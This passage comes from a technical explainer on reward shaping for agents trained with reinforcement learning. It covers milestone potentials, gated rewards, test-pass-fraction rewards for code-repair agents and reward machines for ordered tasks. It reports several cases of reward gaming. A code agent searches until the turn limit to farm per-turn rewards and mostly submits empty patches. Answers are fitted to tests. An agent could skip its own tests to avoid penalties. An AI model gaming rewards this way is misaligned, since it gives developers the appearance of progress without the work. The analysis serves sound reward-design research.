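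Discounting makes the deterrent much larger if the reward is the plain change in Φ. At γ = 0.95, a reward received 20 turns later counts for only 36% as much, so an agent that tears down 0.5 of potential and rebuilds it all 20 turns later still loses 0.32 in discounted reward. With the correct factor of γ in the shaping term, demolishing and rebuilding would reduce the discounted reward no more than idling for the same number of turns.

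With the progress weight of 0.5 that Ma and colleagues use and no discount, the returns from adjacent turns in a rollout differ by exactly the earlier turn's progress reward. If an agent tears down the faulty tables, rebuilds them and passes, the return is 1.125 from the turn that tears them down and 1.375 from the next turn. A rollout that leaves the tables alone and fails has a return of 0 from the same point. Tearing down the tables therefore gets less credit than rebuilding them, but far more than leaving them alone.

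Ma and colleagues' results suggest that penalizing lost progress did no overall harm. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of conversational tool use, the three models reached 84.5%, 89.3% and 92.3%, compared with 81.0%, 85.7% and 89.9% for outcome rewards alone, although the evaluation had only 21 tasks. But GiGPO, which used the same progress rewards with γ = 0.95, fell to 57.0% with the largest model on AppWorld, where outcome rewards alone reached 75.0%. The researchers attribute this drop to the discount. The comparison shows that short-sighted credit is harmful, but it doesn't show that reluctance to undo work was the cause, because they didn't measure how often the agents had to undo their own work.

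### A Pokémon agent that stopped healing

A well-known example of a single loss deterring an agent comes from *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a video by the software engineer Peter Whidden. According to GamesRadar+'s *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent at first ran away from every battle, so Whidden added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in its active party. The agent then deposited several Pokémon in a storage computer at a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their party. The total level dropped sharply, and the agent lost much of its reward. After that, it avoided Pokémon Centers and didn't heal its party until Whidden changed the reward. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden as saying that losing its Pokémon "only one time" was enough to deter the agent.

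The agent could have withdrawn the creatures and regained the reward, so the loss needn't have been permanent over a whole game. It also didn't need to deposit them, which makes this a different problem from the faulty schema. The damage came from the agent learning to avoid the whole building, including the healing service, because of what happened at one computer inside it. Whidden's explanation is plausible, but it is one designer's account of a training run, without a comparison run in which depositing creatures didn't reduce the reward.

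A reward for new records in the total level would have removed the penalty. But ignoring losses can be worse. In later experiments, Pleines and colleagues, including Whidden, rewarded every gain in the party's health and never deducted anything for damage. Agents that started with Bulbasaur learned to fight a creature called Zubat almost endlessly, since each side kept draining health from the other. They healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with Squirtle. None of them reached Cerulean City, the site of the second gym, while 85% of the Squirtle runs did.

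Without the healing reward, 26% of the Bulbasaur runs reached the city. However, the Squirtle agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, and their average fell from 4.19 to 3.94 of the seven milestones. A current-state difference in health would still have rewarded a visit to a Center, but it would have stopped the farming, because damage followed by an equal recovery sums to zero. A first-achievement bonus would not work here, since the party needs healing many times.

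### Gated rewards

A third approach is to reward intermediate steps only if the whole rollout meets a minimum standard. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) tested this on agents that fix bugs in software repositories within 15 turns. The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. At each turn, the agent could also earn up to 0.4 for correct formatting, a successful tool call and the choice of tool. These rewards are for good conduct rather than milestones, but adding them up creates the same kind of problem.

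With plain addition, an agent that searches files for all 15 turns and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a failing patch on turn 3 earns 1.2. The gate sets all the per-turn rewards to zero unless the agent submits a non-empty patch, so the agent that never submits earns −2. The printed formula would also zero these rewards for patches that fail the tests, but the description and the experiments keep them. An agent can still earn more by delaying its submission, because the same failing patch earns 6 on turn 15.

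Sun and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model under both rules and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training | Submits | Changes the repository, then submits | Solves the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain addition, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

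Under plain addition, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the model ran searches until it reached the turn limit. Gating prevented this collapse. But at step 75, only 22.4% of rollouts changed the repository before submitting, and about 71% submitted an empty patch. The model had mostly learned to take a penalty of 1 instead of 2. It still solved only about one issue in 500, so these results don't show whether gating helps an agent solve more tasks. On 50 Linux kernel bugs, the model solved none, although submissions rose from 22% to 86%.

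The strictness of the gate also mattered. When the gate never closed, training collapsed after 75 steps. Submissions improved more slowly when the gate opened only for solved issues than when it opened for any submission. This is some evidence that the per-turn rewards helped once the agent had to submit to receive them.

Gating works with milestone bonuses too. If every flag starts off and G is 1 for a rollout that meets the standard and 0 otherwise, the total reward is

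$$R + G\sum_i w_i f_{i,T}.$$

This amounts to keeping the terminal potential of some rollouts and setting it to zero for the rest. In the migration, the gate might require that the backup still opens at the end. A designer could also give each bonus only if its milestone still holds in the last state. The bonuses then add up to $\sum_i w_i c_i(s_T)$, the same total as the current-state differences.

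### Choosing by type of milestone

The choice mainly depends on whether the finished task still needs the milestone to hold:

| Type of milestone | Example in the migration | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold at the end | The data are in the new tables | Current-state difference |
| Must hold for a while and then stop | The staging table is full | First-achievement bonus, or a check that the next stage also satisfies |
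| Happens once and leaves no record | The agent has warned the staff | First-achievement bonus |
| Rises and falls throughout the task | There is enough free disk space | Current-state difference, or no reward |

If the agent keeps losing milestones of the first type before a rollout ends, a designer may prefer first-achievement bonuses for them early in training, at the risk of rewarding careless work. Current-state differences are safe for these milestones only if the algorithm credits each action with the reward up to the end of the rollout, without a heavy discount. Bonuses depend more on accurate checks, because a flag that turns on by mistake stays on.

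One task can use both rules. With C as the set of milestones that must hold at the end and E as the set that the agent only has to reach once, the potential is

$$\Phi(s, f) = \sum_{i \in C} w_i\,c_i(s) + \sum_{j \in E} w_j\,f_j.$$

On the staging trace, with only the staging table in E, this gives a total of 5. The agent loses no reward for dropping the staging table but still loses reward for dropping a finished one. However, the flags don't record order, so an agent that warns the staff after taking the system offline turns on the same flag as one that warns them beforehand.

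## Test-pass fractions as potentials for software-engineering agents

Software repositories usually come with state checks in the form of unit tests, small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. An agent that fixes a bug should leave all the relevant tests passing, so the tests are milestones that must hold at the end, and a current-state difference suits them. The obvious potential is the fraction of tests that pass, but training on it can teach an agent to leave the code alone, and a higher fraction doesn't always mean the agent is closer to a fix.

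### Old tests and new tests

In a typical training task, the agent gets a repository and a description of an issue, and hidden tests check its patch, the set of changes it made to the files. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the issue, so they fail in the untouched repository and pass after a correct fix. Pass-to-pass tests cover behavior that already works, so they pass at the start and must keep passing.

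The standard outcome reward is 1 if every test of both kinds passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a training run in which agents made partial progress, ran out of budget and received no reward, until training collapsed. The remedy was to submit the patch automatically when the budget ran out and halve the reward if it passed. This rewards correct patches that the agent never submitted, but a patch that fixes four bugs out of five still receives zero.

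Let $o_i(s)$ be 1 if test i passes in repository state s and 0 if it fails. With n tests, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i(s).$$

Developers can also use the test-pass fraction without making it the reward. The starting version of *CoHARL* (2026) uses it to choose which groups of rollouts to keep for training, while the final evaluation is strictly pass or fail.

### Ninety-five old tests and five new ones

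Suppose an issue has 95 pass-to-pass tests and 5 fail-to-pass tests, one for each of five bugs. The table compares the plain fraction of tests passed with a version that gives each kind of test half the total weight.

| Final repository | Old tests passing | New tests passing | Φ, equal weight per test | Change | Φ, half the weight per kind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
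| Four bugs fixed, six old tests broken | 89 | 4 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.87 | +0.37 |
| Everything passes | 95 | 5 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

An agent that does nothing has a potential of 0.95. Rewarding the change in potential subtracts this starting value from every row but keeps the rows in the same order, so the patch that fixes four bugs still scores below no patch at all. Group-relative training cancels a shared starting value anyway, so rewarding the final pass fraction gives the same training signal as rewarding its total change.

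This signal discourages risk. Suppose an attempted fix either succeeds completely or fixes nothing and breaks ten old tests. With equal weight on every test, success gains 0.05 and failure loses 0.10, so the attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. With half the total weight on the tests the fix should make pass and half on the old tests, success gains 0.50 and failure loses about 0.053, so the required success rate falls to about 10%.

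A separate outcome reward also lowers the threshold. If a pass earns 1 and the designer multiplies the change in the plain fraction by 0.25, attempting the fix is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 2.4%. But in a group where every rollout fails, the untouched repository still ranks above the patch with four fixes, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.25 multiplier, so that preference is as strong as it was without scaling.

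With half weights, one fixed bug counts as much as 19 old tests, so an agent that fixes all five bugs but breaks 50 old tests still gains 0.24. Few maintainers would accept that patch. It may still be a useful step towards an acceptable one, depending on why the 50 tests fail, but that reason can't be inferred from the fraction.

### Whether more passing tests mean a nearer solution

A potential guides an agent well if states with higher values are closer to success. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, using programming-contest problems that a model answers in one attempt, without running any code. They trained three models with either the pass rate or the all-or-nothing reward and kept everything else fixed. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 answers per problem. Besides GRPO, they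 used RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, first in a single attempt and then at least once in 16 attempts:

| Model and algorithm | Binary, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Binary, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
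| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Using the pass rate as the reward sped up early training under GRPO, but the advantage faded, and the binary reward solved more problems with 16 attempts in every comparison. The first model had the same outcome under both rewards on 97% of the training problems. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching from the pass rate to the binary reward after the first 256 updates, a crude version of lowering λ to zero as the agent improves. The run that switched rewards solved 40.6% of problems in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, almost exactly the same as with the binary reward alone.

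A lack of variation in the rewards doesn't explain this, because 77.5% of the groups whose rewards weren't all equal contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems on which all 16 answers had failed, applied one small update based on the pass rates, and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its likelihood barely increased. When they added a rewritten correct answer to the group, the same procedure made the known solution clearly more likely.

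A language model then compared each failed answer with the correct one. It labelled an answer helpful if it was close to correct and needed only a small repair, and harmful if it used a different algorithm, was too slow or was fitted to the tests. Of the 318 problems with answers of both kinds, 36.5% had a harmful answer with a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, training would have encouraged at least one harmful answer and discouraged at least one helpful one.

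One problem asks for the product of every number in a grid except one, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that divides enormous integers passes 84% of the tests before it times out, outscoring a flawed program that Li and colleagues consider closer to a proper solution. The labels depend partly on the judge. With other instructions and a second judging model, the share of reversals stayed between 29% and 37%, while the share of conflicting updates ranged from 22% to 58%.

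These results apply most directly to agents whose final pass fraction is part of a single score for the rollout. Adding final progress to the total also brought little or no consistent gain in work by Hu and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. The results are weaker evidence about credit for individual turns. An attempt at a contest problem ends with the answer, even if it is half right, whereas an agent can read the error message and continue from a half-right patch, so a partial state may be worth more to it. However, a contest answer starts from an empty file and has no old tests to break. Li and colleagues leave the question open for agents that work on repositories.

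### When the code doesn't run

The fraction also depends on the tests being able to run. A typo that breaks a file every module imports makes all 100 tests fail, whatever else the agent has done. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 rollouts by two models and evaluated the repository after every edit. The code parsed or compiled at more than 92% of the recorded points on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, but at only 52–57% on SWE-bench Pro, which includes compiled languages.

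Code that doesn't compile passes no tests, so the potential can be zero even when a solution is nearly complete. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, reran the tests on every intermediate solution to 100 contest problems in four languages. When the model Gemma wrote OCaml, 92% of its failing versions failed at compile time. On one problem it was stuck 14 times, alternating between the same broken attempts. It then identified the type error and passed every test with the same algorithm, so the pass fraction rose only at the last edit.

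Some correct routes also require breaking the build. Suppose fixing the five bugs requires a new argument in a function that four modules call as they load. Using half weights, γ = 1 and a kept terminal potential, and leaving out the outcome reward, the rollout looks like this:

| Step | Action | Φ after the step | Reward for the step | Reward from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the function | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
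| 2 | Updates the first module | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | Updates the second module | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | Updates the third module | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | Updates the fourth module | 1 | +1 | +1 |

As with the faulty schema, the agent learns to avoid step 1 if each step is credited with only its own reward. Crediting each step with all the reward that follows fixes this only if the agent finishes. If the budget runs out after step 4, the total is −0.5, so an agent that has done most of the work scores far below one that did nothing.

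While the code doesn't run, a designer could keep using the score of the last version that did. The rewards would then be 0 for the first four steps and +0.5 for the fifth. They still telescope if the state includes the stored score, like the flags for a first-achievement bonus. But the designer has to use the actual score for the final repository, because otherwise an agent that permanently broke the build would receive the same total reward as one that changed nothing.

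*ProgramGym* (2026) uses a related safeguard for agents that rebuild whole programs, where faulty edits can accumulate until nothing compiles. After each round of work, the system compiles a clean copy of the source outside the agent's workspace and saves the version if it compiles. If it doesn't compile and a retry also fails, the system restores the last saved version. Scoring only the saved versions would avoid temporary zeros from code that doesn't compile, but it would also leave long stretches of work unscored.

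### The cost of testing after every edit

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classifies fixing repository issues as a task whose correctness checks can be executed but are resource-intensive. It recommends test results as the main reward, supported by signals that take fewer resources to compute. The checks are resource-intensive partly because each task needs an environment with the right packages. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the prepared environments for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take up 605 GB in the usual format and 89 GB in the paper's lighter format.

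Once an environment exists, a single evaluation is fairly quick compared with the rollout it scores. In Yuan and colleagues' training runs, computing the reward took 10–16 seconds per rollout, while the agent worked for about 230–280 seconds. *Dockerless* (2026) reports longer rollouts, averaging 2,308 seconds, and scoring times of 41–180 seconds across three methods, one of which ran the tests.

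The number of evaluations depends on how often the agent changes the code. Silva and colleagues' rollouts had a median of 52 steps and two edits, with a mean of 3.5 edits. At 3.5 edits per rollout, testing after every edit would take 35–56 seconds with Yuan and colleagues' times, or at most about a quarter of the agent's working time. With the *Dockerless* times, it would add 6–27% to the working time. Testing after all 52 steps would take two to four times as long as the agent's own work in Yuan and colleagues' setting, and most of those runs would test unchanged code. These figures combine different models and tasks, so they are only rough estimates of the testing time.

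The agent doesn't have to wait for test results, because training needs them only when it updates the model. The system can save each patch and test it later on ordinary processors. But *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a record of source changes leaves out installed packages, running services and other products of the agent's work. The patch is still the right thing to score if the final grader also applies only the patch to a fresh environment. If the grader inspects the live machine instead, the intermediate checks need a copy of that machine.

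Another option is to predict the test results. In *SWE-World*, Sun and colleagues trained a language model to write the test report that a patch would produce, then used the model to train agents without running the repository's tests. A potential built on these predictions would inherit the model's errors as well as those caused by flaky or incomplete tests, which *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes for real test runs.

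### Tests that pass and fail together

Counting tests treats each one as a separate piece of progress, but many tests check the same thing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, found that 43% of the tests in R2E-Gym, a set of Python repair tasks, are repetitions of a test function with different inputs. They identify three imbalances in the plain pass rate:

- Multiplicity: a function with a hundred tests counts a hundred times as much as a function with one.
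- Progress and regression: old tests usually far outnumber new ones, as in the example with 95 and 5.
- Difficulty: most tests pass on nearly every attempt, so the hard ones contribute little to the score.

An issue in the data library pandas shows how the number of tests per requirement can skew a pass rate. The fix had to add deprecation warnings for three classes, remove the classes from a module's public names, and keep an existing function working. Three tests checked the warnings, the other two requirements had one test each, and four more tests passed on every attempt. Patch A added only the warnings and passed 7 of 9 tests. Patch B met the other two requirements and passed 6. Patch A has the higher pass rate, although Patch B satisfies more requirements.

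CodeLift estimates which tests belong together from the results of the eight rollouts in a group. Tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches form one test group, and patches that pass exactly the same tests form one patch group. The weight of test group g depends on the share of patch groups that fail it:

$$d_g = \frac{\text{patch groups that fail } g}{\text{all patch groups}}, \qquad w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}.$$

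A final patch's score is the sum of the weights of the test groups it passes. Tests that every patch passes get no weight. On the pandas issue, A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.625.

Applied to the example with 95 and 5 tests, the formula gives a result that depends on the other attempts. Suppose one rollout leaves the repository untouched and another fixes four bugs and breaks six old tests. If these are the only two kinds of patch in the group, the six broken tests form one test group with weight 0.25, the four fixed bugs form another with weight 0.25, and the bug that nobody fixed has weight 0.5. Both patches score 0.25. A third attempt can tip the balance either way:

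| Third attempt in the group | Score of the untouched repository | Score with four fixed and six broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixes two of the same four bugs, breaks nothing | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Fixes nothing, breaks three of the same six tests | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The third attempt splits a group of tests that had looked like a single behavior, which gives that behavior more weight. The formula's estimate of what the tests measure therefore depends on a small sample of patches and can change with the next batch.

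Refitting the weights for each batch also changes the potential during training. Xu and colleagues followed the same test groups over time and found that the average weight fell from 0.460 to 0.434 when more rollouts passed a group, and rose from 0.395 to 0.471 when fewer did. They regard this as a curriculum that shifts attention to whatever the agent still finds hard. The weights are fixed within a single rollout, so changes in the score would still telescope, which satisfies the matching condition for time-varying potentials. But CodeLift keeps the final score as its reward, so changing the weights changes the objective, and two failing patches can swap ranks from one batch to the next. A patch that passes every test still ranks above any failing patch in its group, because it scores 1 and they score less.

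### Slices that earn a level

CodeLift also scores intermediate versions. Whenever the agent runs tests of its own, the system saves the current patch and later runs the hidden tests on it. The results of the agent's own tests don't affect the reward. If the hidden results differ from those of the previous saved version, the system ends a slice of the rollout at that point. Every token in slice i then gets the credit

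$$A_i = S(s_i) - b,$$

where $S(s_i)$ is the score at the end of the slice, computed with the group's weights, and b is the mean final score of the other rollouts.

In a worked example from Xu and colleagues, b is 0.25 and a rollout has three slices. The last two columns below show what potential differences would give instead, assuming that the untouched repository scores 0:

| End of the slice | Score | CodeLift's credit | Change in score | Change from this slice to the end |
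|---|---|---|---|---|
| First saved version | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Second saved version | 0.8 | +0.55 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Final patch | 0.7 | +0.45 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum over slices | | 1.25 | 0.7 | |

The changes in score telescope to 0.7. CodeLift's credits do not telescope, because each one includes the level of the score rather than its change. The last slice made the patch worse and gets +0.45, while the first made the most progress and gets only +0.25. If the agent went from 0.8 down to 0.7 and back up before finishing, the two additional slices would get +0.45 and +0.55, even though their changes in score would cancel.

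CodeLift credits an action only with the score at the end of its own slice. This differs from rewarding the current count after every step, where an agent could idle because each action was also credited with all the later rewards. By the baseline argument, subtracting the score at the start of the slice wouldn't change the average update, apart from side effects of how training normalizes for length and fits the weights. CodeLift therefore trains roughly like an algorithm that credits each slice with its own change in score, and it is greedy in the same way.

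*ReVeal* (2025) combines the two kinds of reward. Each time the model writes code, it earns a reward for the current pass rate and another for the improvement since the previous turn. The improvement terms telescope if their coefficient is constant, while the terms for the current pass rate add up over the turns.

One of Xu and colleagues' cases shows a strength of slice credit. In a NumPy task, the agent made a correct repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote it and left only three passing. Judging the rollout by its final patch alone would give both the repair and the rewrite a credit of −0.524. Slice credit gives the repair +0.143 and only the rewrite −0.524.

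In a task on the web library aiohttp, the agent added a necessary version check but forgot to import a name it used. Passing tests fell from 65 to 63 of 66. The agent then added the import, and all 66 tests passed. The slice containing the version check gets −0.857, although the final solution kept that check. An agent can avoid such a penalty by making cleaner edits, but also by not running its own tests while the code is broken.

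The training records are consistent with both explanations. Over 210 batches, the CodeLift run had 1,047 intermediate slices, compared with 5,741 for a run that used the same weights without slice credit. Xu and colleagues also report fewer and smaller drops in the pass rate late in training. But they measured these drops only between the versions that mark the ends of slices, so an agent that tested less often while its code was broken would also appear to cause fewer drops.

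Saving a version of the code when the agent runs its own tests keeps the added computation low. CodeLift evaluated an average of 2.35 additional patches per rollout and generated no extra rollouts.

### Results on SWE-bench

Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on R2E-Gym with several rewards. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on 266 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro, which more often require changes to several files. The table shows the percentage of issues solved in a single attempt and at least once in eight:

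| Training reward | Verified, 1 attempt | Verified, 8 attempts | Pro, 1 attempt | Pro, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0 | 50.6 | 12.2 | 35.7 |
| Binary | 34.6 | 56.8 | 16.5 | 41.7 |
| Harmonic mean of old and new pass rates | 34.5 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 38.7 |
| Harmonic mean with slice credit | 35.6 | 58.4 | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| Weights from current pass frequencies | 34.5 | 55.4 | 19.5 | 42.9 |
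| CodeLift | 38.3 | 62.8 | 20.2 | 43.2 |

The plain pass rate is missing because its training run collapsed. Xu and colleagues stopped any run whose validation score stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps, and they last evaluated this one at step 50. They stopped a version with fixed weights for test difficulty at the same point.

The cause they found matches the example with 95 and 5 tests. When they scored a common set of patches with the plain pass rate, the average penalty for a net loss of working behavior was 3.71 times the average reward for a net gain. With CodeLift's weights, the ratio was 1.08. Near the end of the collapsed run, 58.3% of all positive credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. At the same stage of CodeLift's run, 81.6% of the positive credit went to patches that raised the pass rate.

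The harmonic mean resembles giving each kind of test half the weight, except that a patch that fixes no bugs scores zero. It prevented the collapse but did no better than the binary reward in a single attempt, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for contest problems. Balancing old and new tests removes the incentive to do nothing, but the score still doesn't reliably measure how close a patch is to a full solution.

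CodeLift leads the binary reward by about 3.7 percentage points in a single attempt on both benchmarks, but on Pro it leads the next-best reward by less than one point. Its weights gave 75% of groups a usable signal, compared with 48% for the binary reward.

The contribution of slice credit is harder to judge. Removing it lowered the single-attempt score by 2.5 points on Verified and 0.3 on Pro. But there were only 1,047 intermediate slices across 210 batches of 512 rollouts, or about five per batch, so slicing directly changed the credit in roughly one rollout in a hundred. So few changes could have produced the 2.5-point difference, but it may also be due to chance. Xu and colleagues trained each Qwen3 version only once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between issues, not between training runs.

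CodeLift again beat the binary reward when the main comparison was repeated with a coding model and a different training set. On Verified, it solved 2.2 percentage points more issues in four attempts with RLOO and 4.4 points more with GRPO. On Pro, the gains in a single attempt were 1.7 points with RLOO and 1.0 with GRPO. All these tasks were in Python, where most intermediate versions of the code at least parse, so the results don't show how well the method would work in languages where half of the intermediate versions fail to compile.

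## Reward machines for milestones that depend on order

The milestone count can't detect that an agent migrated the shop's schema before taking the backup, because a backup written afterwards still exists and opens. A stricter check could look for the old table layout inside the file, but the agent can convert the new tables back to that layout and save them as the backup. If the migration lost no information, the disk ends up with the same contents as in the right order, so no check of the final workspace can distinguish the two rollouts. The order still matters because, in the wrong one, the shop's records had no backup while the agent was changing them.

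Language models often carry out steps in the wrong order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gave seven models procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls and scored the calls against six groups of rules. Every model scored lowest on the rules for the overall order of the calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. The rates may differ for real work, because the tools did simple arithmetic under names like "tool_a" and some violations came from models that batched calls they should have made one after another.

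### States, events and labels

A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the agent and changes state when certain events happen. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set of events P by its five parts:

- U holds the machine states, of which there are finitely many;
- $u_0$ is the machine state at the start of every rollout;
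- F holds the terminal states, in which the machine stops;
- $\delta_u: U \times 2^P \to U \cup F$ is the transition function, which gives the next machine state;
- $\delta_r: U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function, which gives the reward for the step.

The symbol $2^P$ stands for the set of all subsets of P. The machine's input at each step is the subset of events that are true at that step, called the label. The labelling function L(s, a, s′) computes the label from the workspace before the step, the action and the workspace after it. If the machine is in state u, it moves to $\delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$ and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$.

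In the general version, each machine state supplies a reward function of s, a and s′ instead of a number. The reward can then depend on details that the events leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition with one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure that the agent can't repair, both of which the migration needs.

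### A machine for the migration

The four state checks can serve as the events: b for the backup, m for the migrated schema, d for the loaded data and v for the verified totals. The label for a step is the set of checks that pass after it.

| Machine state before the step | Checks after the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no backup yet | neither b nor m | $u_0$ | 0 |
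| $u_0$ | b but not m | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | m | rejecting | 0 |
| $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$ | not m | $u_1$: backup taken | 0 |
| $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$ | m but not d | $u_2$: schema migrated | 0 |
| $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$ | m and d but not v | $u_3$: data loaded | 0 |
| $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$ | m, d and v | accepting | 1 |

The next table shows two rollouts. One is the earlier trace, in which the agent breaks and repairs the schema, with a sixth step added to verify the totals. In the other, the agent migrates first.

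| Step | Backup first | Checks | Machine state | Schema first | Checks | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the backup | b | $u_1$ | Migrates the schema | m | rejecting |
| 2 | Migrates the schema | b, m | $u_2$ | Writes a backup | b, m | rejecting |
| 3 | Drops a table | b | $u_1$ | Loads the data | b, m, d | rejecting |
| 4 | Restores the table | b, m | $u_2$ | Verifies the totals | b, m, d, v | rejecting |
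| 5 | Loads the data | b, m, d | $u_3$ | | | |
| 6 | Verifies the totals | b, m, d, v | accepting | | | |

Both rollouts finish with all four checks passing, but the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. A designer could stop the second rollout after step 1, since nothing the agent does later can change the result. A rollout that runs out of budget in $u_3$ reaches neither terminal state, and Parac and colleagues call its trace incomplete.

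Only part of this machine's state records what happened earlier. Once the agent has taken the backup in time, the current checks determine whether the machine is in $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$. Merging those three states would leave every reward in the table unchanged, but keeping them separate lets a designer assign a measure of progress to each.

The machine also has two weaknesses. It checks the backup only once, so an agent could delete the file just before migrating. Further transitions out of $u_1$ could catch this. And if one script takes the backup and then migrates the schema, the label after that single command contains both b and m, so the machine rejects the rollout even though the order was correct. To avoid this, the labelling function could take the order from the script's log, or the environment could require separate commands.

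### Why the reward becomes Markov

The reward is not Markov if the state is only the workspace. Suppose two agents start from identical disks and run the same command to verify the totals. The agent that took its backup in time earns 1 and the other earns 0, so s, a and s′ don't determine the reward.

Now let the state be the pair (s, u). Write h for everything that happened before the current step. The machine is deterministic and always starts in $u_0$, so h fixes the current machine state u. Assume that the workspace itself is Markov, meaning that it moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) whatever happened earlier. Then

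$$
P(s', u' \mid h, s, a) =
\begin{cases}
p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')),\\
0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

and the reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$. The history h enters these expressions only through u. The next pair and the reward therefore depend only on the current pair and the action, which is the Markov property. The proof also needs the label to depend on nothing except s, a and s′.

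Researchers call this combination the product of the environment and the machine. A policy earns the same rewards in the product as when the machine runs separately, so any algorithm that finds optimal policies for Markov rewards can solve the ordered task. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that the agent's policy then needs to read only s and u, rather than the entire history, provided the agent can evaluate the labelling function. The flags behind first-achievement bonuses work the same way, with one machine state for each combination of flags, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

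### What finite memory can express

A machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. With more states, a machine can give different rewards for the same step after different histories, as long as finitely many regular expressions can distinguish those histories. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. "Poll the service until it responds, then deploy" and "fetch the two files in either order, then merge them" are both regular.

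Tasks that require unlimited counting are not regular, so a reward machine with finitely many states cannot represent them. One example is a task where an agent may open any number of database transactions and must close every one. If the machine has k states, there are k + 1 possible numbers of openings from 0 to k, so two of them, i and a larger number j, must leave the machine in the same state. After i closings, the machine gives the same output in both cases, but only the agent that opened i transactions has closed them all. If the task allows at most 50 open transactions, a finite machine can keep count with one state for each number from 0 to 50.

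Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to reward machines in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*. A stack is a list that the machine extends and shortens only at one end. In their example, an agent walks through a maze to a treasure and must return by the same route. An agent that has to undo configuration changes in reverse order faces a similar task.

The stack makes the product much larger, because its contents become part of the state. With four directions and up to 20 recorded moves, about 1.5 trillion stacks are possible. But in the maze, the agent needs only the top symbol to choose its next move, which leaves five cases, including the empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when the top few symbols are enough. Another extension gives the machine counters. Two counters are enough to express anything a computer program can recognize,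 but the product again grows with the values the counters can take.

Designers don't have to draw these machines by hand. They can write the requirement in linear temporal logic over finite traces, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use to supervise agents' tool calls. It adds four operators to ordinary logic: X (at the next step), F (at some step from now on), G (at every step from now on) and U (until). The migration task becomes

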